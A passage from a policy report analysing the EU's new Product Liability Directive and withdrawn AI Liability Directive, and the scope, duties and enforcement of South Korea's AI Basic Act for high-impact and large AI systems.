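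| The software is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The patient would probably turn to the last presumption, because a missed tumour is not an obvious malfunction like the legislators' example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The European Parliament and Council wrote this presumption with machine learning in mind. The patient has to give reasons why proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

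The patient then has to show that a defect is likely. Suppose an expert compares the software's error rate with that of similar products and puts the chance of a defect at 60%. That estimate would be too low in a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, but it might be enough under Article 10. The patient may need the same presumption to establish causation.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely" and leaves national courts to decide, case by case, what is excessively difficult. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, because it generally forbids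 stricter or more lenient national rules.

### What a breach of the AI Act proves

A breach of a safety requirement in the AI Act can lead a court to presume a defect. The legislators gave the example of a product without a logging function required by law, and the AI Act requires one in high-risk systems. A breach of the Act's data requirements could have the same effect. Suppose the provider trained the scan reader almost entirely on images from one make of scanner, although hospitals use several, and the software missed a tumour on an image from another make. The requirement for representative data exists partly to prevent such failures, so the patient would have a good argument for the presumption. A failure to register the system would not help the patient's case, because registration does not protect anyone from a missed tumour.

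This route will be of limited use in its first years. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products do not apply until August 2028, and older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The EU postponed these requirements, so victims must also wait to use them as a means of proof. A patient injured in 2027, for example, can rely on breaches of medical-device law but not on breaches of these requirements.

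Meeting the requirements does not free a provider from liability. Courts consider safety rules when deciding whether a product is defective, but the public may be entitled to expect more than the legal minimum. The defence in Article 11 applies only if compliance caused the defect, for example if a regulation prescribed an alarm threshold that made a device dangerous. The AI Act leaves design largely to the provider, so it will seldom require a defective one. Shavell recommends broadly this combination of regulation and liability.

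### The remaining defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. The developer of a component can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. For example, the developer of the general-purpose model might argue that the scan reader's provider had told it to shorten every report to three sentences.

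The development-risk defence is more important for AI. It exempts a manufacturer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. A provider might argue that no existing test could have revealed why its neural network failed on one unusual scan. A recital weakens that argument by stating that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer would also struggle to prove that a failure on unfamiliar scanners was undiscoverable if a test on such scanners would have revealed it.

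Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries, including Germany, that have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland still excludes it. A patient in Helsinki could therefore receive compensation when a patient in Berlin harmed by the same kind of failure would not.

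### Updates and time limits

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product was on the market. This defence is much narrower for software because the manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It is liable for defects caused by its own updates, machine learning within its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

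Suppose a hospital installs new scanners in 2029 and the scan reader, accurate until then, begins to miss tumours. If the provider could have supplied an update to keep the software safe but did not, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the problem arose after the sale. The directive makes companies liable for harm caused by a lack of updates, although it does not oblige them to supply any. If the provider supplied the update but the hospital never installed it, the provider is in a better position, and the patient may have to bring a fault claim against the hospital.

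The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and a company liable for it. This helps patients who learn only later that software contributed to the diagnosis. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year liability period, but ordinary updates do not. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product-safety law. The AI Act's exception for planned changes might therefore spare a provider both a new assessment and a new liability period, even if little of the original software is left after ten years.

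### Many countries are late

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve others had prepared drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since caught up by passing a new product liability law. The Bundestag, the German parliament, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the governing coalition confirmed that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and on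 4 December Januschewsky found that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

Victims can lose out on their new rights if a member state is late in putting the directive into national law. An EU directive binds member states, and a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read a new disclosure duty into it. The victim might also claim compensation from the state for its delay, but this would require a second and probably slower lawsuit.

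Some differences will remain even after every country has acted. Denmark, for instance, wants to keep its own fault rule for distributors. Under that rule, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, the distributor must show that it did not make the product dangerous.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault claims, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. These include claims against deployers, such as the hospital or an employer, and claims for harms outside product liability, such as discrimination. The proposal would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new grounds for compensation.

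Legal 500, a guide to law firms, identifies disclosure (Article 3) and a presumption of causation (Article 4) as the two main tools of the proposed AI Liability Directive. Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the victim had sued. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed a breach of its duty of care.

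Article 4 covered the link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. Suppose an employer ignores the instructions for its hiring software, which require a person to check low rankings for bias, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant would have had to prove the employer's fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the harm. The court would then have presumed that the fault led to the output, unless the employer disproved it.

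The applicant would still have needed to discover the software's role and prove that somebody was at fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file records that its legal affairs committee asked for a further study, which the Parliament's research service published in September 2024. Stieffatre reports in *AI Liability Directive should be extended and include strict liability* that the study favoured a broader law on software liability. It also urged the Commission to take account of a 2020 resolution in which the Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, under which the applicant would not have had to prove fault.

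### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025)). The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive. It promised to assess whether to make another proposal. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to a timeline from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body (*Artificial intelligence liability directive*).

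Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the decision. The internal market committee's draft opinion called the directive "premature and unnecessary" (BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, 2025). In that committee, the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew group and the far-right Patriots opposed the proposal, and the EPP wanted an assessment before any new legislation (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*).

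Axel Voss, the EPP member responsible for the file in the legal affairs committee, disagreed with much of his own group. He argued that companies already face 27 different national liability laws and that common rules could help them (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). His adviser Kai Zenner also argued that a clear route to redress could build trust and so increase demand for European AI (Simmons & Simmons, *AI Liability Directive*, 2025). Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission to ask for an updated directive (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

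On 10 June 2026, Italy's government gave preliminary approval to a decree under which a court would presume causation after a breach of the AI Act. According to Legal 500, the decree would also give victims access to technical documentation, let them sue in their local court, and allow claims directly against the liable party's insurer. The text may still change, but it gives some support to the argument about fragmentation. If other countries adopt their own rules, companies that welcomed the withdrawal as simplification may have more liability laws to deal with.

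### The dispute of October 2026

The withdrawal came up again in a European Parliament debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover development and testing, where AI agents had recently caused harm. Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

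Voss was again an exception to the party division. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements and mandatory testing before release. Shortly before the debate, Benifei had argued that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

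Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who helped lead the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, spoke for the opponents. She argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some not yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. According to the interviewer in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

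From 9 December, EU law will treat AI much as it treats phone chargers when either injures someone. The Product Liability Directive also helps victims deal with technical complexity, but nobody yet knows how well that will work in court. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rewrite product liability law again soon. The Commission must evaluate the directive by the end of 2030, when there may be enough judgments to learn from.

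That reason does not apply to the rejected job applicant, because the directive does not help the applicant however courts interpret it. The AI Act, which Kokalari refers to, does not help the applicant either, since it provides no compensation. *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that cases of discrimination and reputational harm are usually worth little money and hard to prove. A victim who expects to recover €5,000 will not spend €20,000 on an expert to examine the software. Easier access to evidence would probably help such victims more than another increase in fines.

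Harm to competitiveness is a more serious objection to strict liability than to the directive the Commission withdrew. That directive would have exposed companies to disclosure costs and more lawsuits, but they would have paid only for harm linked to their own fault. Supporters would still have to overcome the resistance Síkela described, because national governments in the Council must agree to any new directive.

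## South Korea: which systems count as high-impact

South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for high-risk AI are due to start. They come from the AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024. Lawmakers largely followed the EU's model, but while merging nineteen bills into one, a committee replaced "high-risk" with "high-impact", a term from a Canadian bill.

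Lawmakers knew the Act was unfinished. According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee wanted the law to set off "with the passenger doors open" and left changes to later amendments. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is a critic of the Act and led the drafting of one proposal to amend it. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, used a decree and guidelines instead of seeking amendments to settle which systems and companies the rules on high-impact AI cover.

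### Two conditions and ten areas

Under Article 2(4), an AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights and it operates in a listed area. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives ten areas. Five mainly concern safety: energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear materials and facilities, and transport. The others mainly concern rights: the provision of health care, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals "such as employment and loan assessments", decisions by public bodies that affect the public, and the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school. The government can add areas by presidential decree.

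The list resembles Annex III of the EU's AI Act, but its education heading stops at secondary school, while the EU's covers every level. Software that grades university essays could qualify only under the Korean heading on decisions about individuals, whose examples follow the words "such as" and so are not exhaustive. Under that heading, a company has to judge how much its system affects people's rights and obligations, whereas in the EU it can check whether Annex III lists its specific use. The Korean Act bans no AI practices outright, so a social scoring system, which the EU forbids, would at most be high-impact in Korea.

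### The company reviews its own system

Article 33 requires a company to review in advance whether the AI it provides, or builds into a product or service, is high-impact. According to Eichen's analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the company must also document the review. If the company is unsure, it may ask the science minister to confirm whether the system is high-impact. The minister must then decide and may set up an expert committee for advice. Article 33 itself sets no deadline for the decision and leaves the remaining procedural details to presidential decree.

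Companies do not have to request confirmation of whether their system is high-impact. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on the duties of companies that provide high-impact AI, explains that a company that already considers its system high-impact can skip confirmation and carry out those duties.

A company with a borderline system may hesitate to ask the ministry whether it is high-impact, since a finding that it is would bring duties. A finding that it is not offers limited protection because, as Eichen points out, the ministry's view does not bind a court. It would still be useful in practice, since the ministry also enforces the Act and is unlikely to contradict its own answer.

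If a company doesn't ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, outsiders may never learn that it considered the question. Unlike the EU's rules, Article 33 doesn't require an entry in a public database, so a rejected job applicant in Seoul cannot look up how the maker of the hiring software classified it.

### How the guideline and the decree narrowed the class

The ministry published a draft guideline on classification in September 2025 and issued the final version on the day the Act took effect. It revised that version a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*, 2026). Companies first check whether the system operates in a listed area, and then whether its possible effect is significant.

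The draft already left companies considerable discretion in the second step. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) explains that companies were to consider the nature of the right at stake, how far the system raises the risk to it, the system's benefits, and its social acceptability. Under that approach, a system that seriously harms a few people might not count as high-impact because it helps many others.

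Eichen reports that, under the final version, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority reviews the substance of its output and makes the final decision. The system is more likely to qualify if the person only approves what it proposes. For decisions about individuals, companies also consider whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights, and whether that person can recover from the harm. Park's summary of the guideline shows how the ministry applied the test in each area.

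| Area in the Act | What the guideline treats as high-impact |
|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water | Fully automated supply |
| Provision of health care | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | Devices in class 4, the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations | Certain uses |
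| Decisions about individuals | Fully automated hiring, and certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Self-driving cars at level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain traffic and safety systems |
| Public services | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking or cost |
| Schools | Placement tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary education |

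The hospital's scan reader would count as a high-impact medical device only if it were in class 4, so a scan reader in one of the middle classes could be high-risk in the EU but not high-impact in Korea.

The EU and Korea differ more on hiring software. In the EU, software that scores applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter checks every score. In Korea, the same software is generally not high-impact if the recruiter checks the scores properly. But the developer has to classify the software before launch, when it cannot know how carefully its customers will check the results. One customer's recruiter may have an hour to approve 400 rankings, or nine seconds for each, while another's may read every application in full. The developer could require proper review by contract, but Article 33 does not oblige it to find out whether the review happens.

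The Enforcement Decree, which sets out the details of the Act, further reduces the practical importance of the high-impact class. Park reports that the decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties for high-impact AI if they comply with the laws of their own sector. Several of these are autonomous machines that remain in the class after the guideline removes many systems that people supervise.

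Just before the Act took effect, the ministry said that few existing uses other than self-driving cars at level 4 or above would qualify as high-impact, and that the rules were aimed at future risks. A level 4 car drives itself under set conditions and does not need a person ready to take over. The decree exempts these cars from at least some of the duties.

The remark also seems to conflict with parts of the guideline. The entries for loans and school exams do not require full automation, and software for both already exists. An essay grader in a secondary school could well be high-impact, even if a teacher confirms the grades. A company that relied on the ministry's remark alone might misclassify such a system.

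### Who has duties, and whom they protect

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators". These are AI developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and AI-using business operators, which use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. A company can be both. A "user" receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person" is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by one. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean Act defines affected persons, but it requires companies to do very little for them.

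In the ministry's view, a company that only uses AI in its own business, such as an employer using hiring software, is a user and not an "AI-using business operator", because it provides no AI to anyone. This reading gives more weight to the word "provide" than to the word "using". The term itself appears to cover such an employer, and many readers at first took it to mean a deployer in the EU sense.

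Park illustrates the result with an example in which Company A develops hiring software, B resells it unchanged, C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies to C for a job.

| | EU AI Act | Korean Act as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider, with most of the duties | AI developer and AI-using business operator, with duties |
| B, reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties such as checking the CE mark | AI-using business operator, with duties |
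| C, employer | Deployer, with duties of its own | User, whom A and B must protect |
| D, job applicant | Affected person, whom A and C must protect | Affected person, with little protection |

If the software is high-impact, Korean law requires notice to the user that the service runs on AI. The user is C, which bought the software and presumably knows this already, so on the ministry's reading nobody has to tell D. EU law, however, requires C to inform D, because C uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people.

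D may be excluded at an earlier step, because the guideline covers only fully automated hiring. If C's recruiter properly reviews the rankings, the software is generally not high-impact, and A and B have none of these duties towards anyone.

The Act's provision on impact assessment mentions people's basic rights, but companies only have to "endeavor" to carry out an assessment, and the ministry cannot fine them or issue an order if they do not. The ministry's guideline on duties also recommends considering affected persons where the software does not directly affect the user. Park objects that the Act provides no basis for some of these recommendations. The guideline is not binding, so D could not insist on them.

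Park compares AI with pollution because both can affect people who have no contract with the company responsible. Environmental law protects everyone a product may harm, including people who never bought it. He suggests that the ministry's history as a telecommunications regulator may have contributed to the confusion. Telephone companies have power over their subscribers, including businesses, so a regulator has reason to protect subscribers. A start-up that sells hiring software to a large employer has no comparable power over that employer, which can negotiate its contract. D has no contract with the start-up and probably does not know its name.

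The ministry left C out because, if every company that uses AI were an operator, the Act would reach banks, hospitals, factories and shops in every industry. But the ministry could not simply delete the duties that would naturally fall on C, so it assigned them to A and B. A reseller such as B now has to deal with risks in a workplace it may never see.

CCIA (2025), a Washington-based trade association for technology companies, also asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into services for others. It wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of a product or service, not companies that build AI into their own services. Those companies would then presumably have duties rather than a right to protection.

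A company's legal role also changes if it alters the software. For example, the Ministry of Science and ICT treats a company that builds a hiring system on someone else's general-purpose model as a developer of high-impact AI, because the company has given the model a new purpose. Park notes that the guidelines still do not specify whether the high-impact rules apply to the general-purpose model's developer in such a case.

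A court could reject the ministry's interpretation. Park argues that "AI-using business operator" more naturally means a deployer, because of its wording and because lawmakers modelled the Act on the EU's. Eichen also reads the term more broadly than Park says the ministry does, to include companies that use ready-made AI systems to provide services. On that reading, the duty to give notice appears to apply when those systems are high-impact. Eichen's reading would help a bank's customers more than it would help D, since an employer does not obviously provide a service to the people it rejects.

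### The bank that provides no AI

In the hiring chain, at least A and B have duties if the software is high-impact, but if a company develops the software for itself, there may be no operator at all. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, according to the ZDNet Korea article *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). For example, a bank that builds its own model to score loan applicants could argue that it is not a developer, because it provides the model to nobody, and not an AI-using business operator, because its service is lending.

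Kang did not claim that the law exempts such a bank, but asked for clearer definitions to rule out that reading. But the ministry's classification guideline gives the reading some support. According to Park, the guideline excludes companies that offer the results of AI as their product or service, and a bank could describe a loan decision that way.

Exempting companies that build models for their own use would have odd consequences. Suppose two banks use identical high-impact scoring models, one bought from a vendor and one built in-house. The vendor has to manage its model's risks, explain how it works and keep records. The bank that built its own model would have none of these duties, although it rejects the same people for the same reasons. Large banks can most easily afford to build their own models, so the exemption would favour companies that score many people. EU law avoids this gap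 because the second bank would be both provider and deployer.

If the bank is not an operator, it also has no duty under the Act to tell applicants that AI scores them. Kang pointed out that people can challenge a result or seek redress only if they know AI played a part in it.

Kang also asked whether the heading on decisions about individuals, which lists employment and loan assessments, extends to insurance pricing, automated investing, or personnel decisions after hiring. The EU list includes the pricing of life and health insurance, so its coverage of those two products is clear.

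The Korean guideline's criteria do not make clear whether insurance pricing and automated investment services are high-impact. Most people can recover from a slightly higher car insurance premium, but someone with a chronic illness may not recover from being priced out of health cover. An automated investment service can lose a customer's savings, but the customer chose to use it. Kang proposed defining the high-impact class precisely enough for companies to tell whether their services belong in it, but did not propose including all these services. Some companies are considering creating their own "medium-risk" group for services that fall outside the class but could still harm consumers.

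A similar difficulty arises when staff consult a score before they decide, because someone has to establish how much the score influenced the decision. The bank's records are probably the best evidence, but the Act does not require the bank to keep them if it is not an operator.

### The case for a narrow class

The ministry narrowed the class partly in response to concerns about overlapping regulation. Medical devices, nuclear plants and cars already have their own safety laws, and a second set of documents would not necessarily make them safer. The ministry also wanted to keep regulation to a minimum while companies adapted. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, the ministry promised to impose no fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

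Companies had reason to ask for more time. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed in December 2025 said they did not feel ready to comply. Industry representatives warned of double regulation and complained that the scope of high-impact AI was ambiguous (Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days*). A broad definition of high-impact AI would also have subjected Korean companies to duties that their European competitors do not yet have.

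The argument about overlap is convincing for a self-driving car or a scan reader, which another authority examines. It is less convincing for hiring software, which does not go through a comparable safety approval before sale. Narrowing the class through a guideline also leaves companies at legal risk, because a court may later read the Act more broadly. An amendment would have given them more certainty.

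### Objections and proposals to widen it

Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had campaigned for a law closer to the EU's, with bans on certain practices. The day after the Act took effect, Minbyun, People's Solidarity and two digital rights groups accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. A report on AI in Korea (APC, 2025) lists the narrow scope of high-impact AI, weak penalties and inadequate remedies for affected persons among the main points of dispute.

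The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, took much the same position. It opposed postponing the Act in September 2025, and in December it asked the ministry to improve the draft decree to protect human dignity and other rights. Lee reports that the commission expected the decree to create gaps and loopholes because it was unclear. The in-house loan model that Kang described eleven months later is a good example.

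Industry and civil society therefore agree that the definition is unclear but want to change it in opposite directions. Lee suggests that the ministry work with the authorities responsible for each sector to define high-impact systems use by use. This would make the class more predictable without necessarily making it larger. It would not help applicant D unless the rules on who counts as an operator also changed.

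Park reports that the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has called for amendments to correct the Act's structural flaws. Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, iNews24). Seven of them were before the Science and ICT Committee in early August, and two were open for public comment.

One bill, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers, would directly widen the high-impact class. It would add AI that significantly influences decisions on job placement, task allocation and personnel management, both for employees and for other people who provide labour. This would settle Kang's question about personnel decisions after hiring. The wording on influence could also cover software whose proposals a manager reviews, although the ministry might again interpret it narrowly.

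Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine others instead proposed a separate category for AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Their bill would let the state designate and supervise these models. This would address dangerous capabilities but do little for people whom an ordinary scoring system treats unfairly.

Jeon's bill, as 안 describes it, changes which systems count as high-impact but keeps the same definition of an operator. On the ministry's reading, a delivery company that assigns shifts with a vendor's software would still be a user, and the vendor would have the duties. If the company wrote the software itself, it could make the same argument as Kang's bank, that it does not provide AI to anyone.

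## South Korea: duties before launch and the gap on liability

Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires an operator whose system is high-impact to take measures in five areas: risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight and records. The operator draws up its own plans, and the Act does not require approval from an official or outside assessor before release. Article 30 only requires a provider of high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain outside verification or certification beforehand.

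### The five duties in Article 34

Suppose a start-up sells employers software that interviews job applicants by video and rejects some without human review. Because these rejections are fully automated, the software is high-impact even under the ministry's narrow guideline.

The start-up needs a risk management plan and people responsible for carrying it out. Under the ministry's guideline on duties, which Park sets out item by item, the start-up should identify, analyse and deal with risks, and improve the plan over time. One obvious risk is that the software gives lower scores to applicants with a regional accent or a stammer.

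The explanation duty covers the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, but only as far as technically feasible. This limit matters for large neural networks, because their developers may be unable to tell which feature of a job interview led to a rejection. Park also objects that the same items apply to every kind of high-impact AI. A rejected job applicant needs to know the criteria for the decision, while someone who lives near a nuclear plant would learn more from test protocols and incident logs.

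User protection includes checking the data, testing the system, monitoring it after release and acting on feedback. The ministry interprets the Act's "user" in this case as the employer. The guideline also recommends considering the views of affected persons every three or six months, which will be difficult for a start-up that never meets the job applicants.

For human oversight, the start-up has to decide when and how people can intervene. The guideline's items include error detection, a way to switch the system off, regular inspections and staff training. Park notes that a developer usually has no means of intervening once a customer is using the system. The start-up can build the off switch, but the employer decides whether anyone watches the software closely enough to use it. *AI가 일하기 시작...책임은 누가 어떻게 지나* (안, 2026), a column by a lawyer who advises companies, describes an employee who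 approves thousands of AI results a day, spending a few seconds on each. 안 does not consider this real oversight, which requires enough time to understand the reasons for a result and the authority to overturn it. The seller's duty does not ensure that an employer gives its recruiters that time.

The start-up must keep documents on all these measures for five years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). It must also post on its website or at its premises the main points of its risk and explanation plans, its user protection measures, and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system. It may leave out trade secrets. A rejected applicant who knows which product the employer used can therefore find out whom to contact, but the Act does not require the employer to name it.

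The Ministry of Science and ICT provides a form for these documents, a checklist, and a completed example for hiring. Small companies will find them useful. But the items mostly describe procedures, so a company can complete them all and still sell software that rejects too many good applicants.

### Sectoral laws that replace the duties

Article 34(3) treats a company as having complied if it has taken equivalent measures. This is the basis for the decree's exemptions for medical products, nuclear facilities and self-driving vehicles. A maker of digital medical products, for instance, can rely on its compliance with the Digital Medical Products Act.

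For these products, the replacement may be stricter than the original. The food and drug safety ministry must approve a medical device in the highest risk class before it is sold, which is a much stronger check than a plan the manufacturer writes for itself. Companies whose products are not covered by such a law, including the start-up, face only the weaker check.

According to Min in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the draft decree of September 2025 exempted a company that provides a service using someone else's AI from taking separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations. Min thinks this lets the vast majority of businesses escape the duties. Park, by contrast, objects that the guideline of January 2026 still lists most of the duties for resellers, many of which are start-ups with few resources. A reseller that doesn't change the software can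 reasonably rely on the developer's tests, but neither company can test how an employer will use it.

### An impact assessment without a sanction

Under Article 35, companies need only "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights, but the decree specifies what an assessment should contain. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft version required a company to identify the people or groups who might be affected and the rights at stake. The company also had to describe the likely social and economic effects and how people would use the system, choose indicators for measuring the effects, and plan how to prevent harm, repair losses and make improvements. The guideline that the Ministry of Science and ICT issued on 22 January 2026 divides the work into preparation, the assessment itself and follow-up. It includes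 a report form and examples of how particular AI functions can infringe rights. The ministry plans to revise the guideline once the EU publishes its own template.

For example, the start-up would have to consider applicants with disabilities, because Article 35 requires an assessment to reflect the characteristics of groups that have difficulty using AI. Shin & Kim report that a draft amendment to the decree, scheduled for 21 July 2026, added job seekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break and others to these groups. An assessment of hiring software would therefore cover job seekers both as the people the software evaluates and as a vulnerable group.

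The ministry expects the company that provides the service to make the assessment, while the EU gives a similar task to certain deployers. The start-up doesn't know whether its next customer will use the software to hire five engineers or two thousand warehouse workers. Park says that companies in this position have to conduct "imaginary assessments". The employer knows how it will use the software, but the ministry considers it only a user and so doesn't expect it to make the assessment.

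Public procurement is the main incentive to have high-impact AI assessed. State bodies that want to use such AI must give "priority consideration" to products that have undergone an assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls this use of procurement relatively novel. The incentive could work well for software that ministries or public hospitals buy, but a start-up that sells only to private employers gains nothing from it. Article 35 also sets no weight for priority consideration relative to price or quality.

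A newer rule probably weakens the incentive to assess a product's effects on people's rights. Since July 2026, Article 16(3) has directed state bodies to give priority to AI products in general. Under the draft amendment to the decree, a product could qualify if an industry association confirmed that it used AI. A supplier could then get this priority without an assessment, though it would still need one to get the separate priority for assessed products.

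Public bodies that deploy AI will have a firmer duty from 28 February 2027, when a separate law on AI in public administration will require them to conduct impact assessments. Park would limit compulsory assessments to the public sector at first, to avoid burdening every industry. A private employer's software would still go unassessed under this plan, although applicants have the least protection there. In a January 2026 interview in the journal *한국건강형평연구*, Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, one of the groups that had campaigned for a stricter Act, argued that affected people should take part in assessments. Jang also wanted the National Human Rights Commission to be involved because, in Jang's view, the science ministry approaches AI from industry's point of view.

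### Models above 10²⁶ operations

Article 32 imposes separate safety duties on very large systems, whatever their area of use. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, during training. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold when trained on about 33 trillion tokens.

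Article 32 applies only to AI systems that meet the compute requirement, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A developer of a large model could therefore argue that the article does not apply because the model's technology is no longer state of the art.

A company whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the science minister. Under Article 34, by contrast, a company publishes a summary but does not routinely send anything to the ministry. Article 32 leaves the details of submission to a ministerial notice and does not itself require the minister's approval before release.

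These duties apply to few companies. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that only a few American ones probably had, including Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Min notes that the Korean threshold is ten times the European one. A foreign developer that exceeds certain limits, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative, who submits the results on its behalf.

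Park doubts that training compute is still a good measure, because models that reason at length also gain ability from the compute they use while answering. A model trained with half the threshold could be more dangerous than a larger one that answers at once. However, a compute figure is easy to check, while a test of dangerous capabilities would require the ministry to judge the results.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

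If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect premises and demand documents. If it finds one, it can order the company to correct the problem or suspend the activity. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), but breaching most of the safety duties does not directly lead to a fine.

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
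| Failing to appoint a representative in Korea, for foreign companies that need one | Fine |
| Failing to label AI-generated content | Corrective order, with a fine for disobeying it |
| Failing to take the Article 34 measures | Corrective order, with a fine for disobeying it |
| Failing to meet the Article 32 duties for large systems | Corrective order, with a fine for disobeying it |
| Skipping the Article 35 impact assessment | None |

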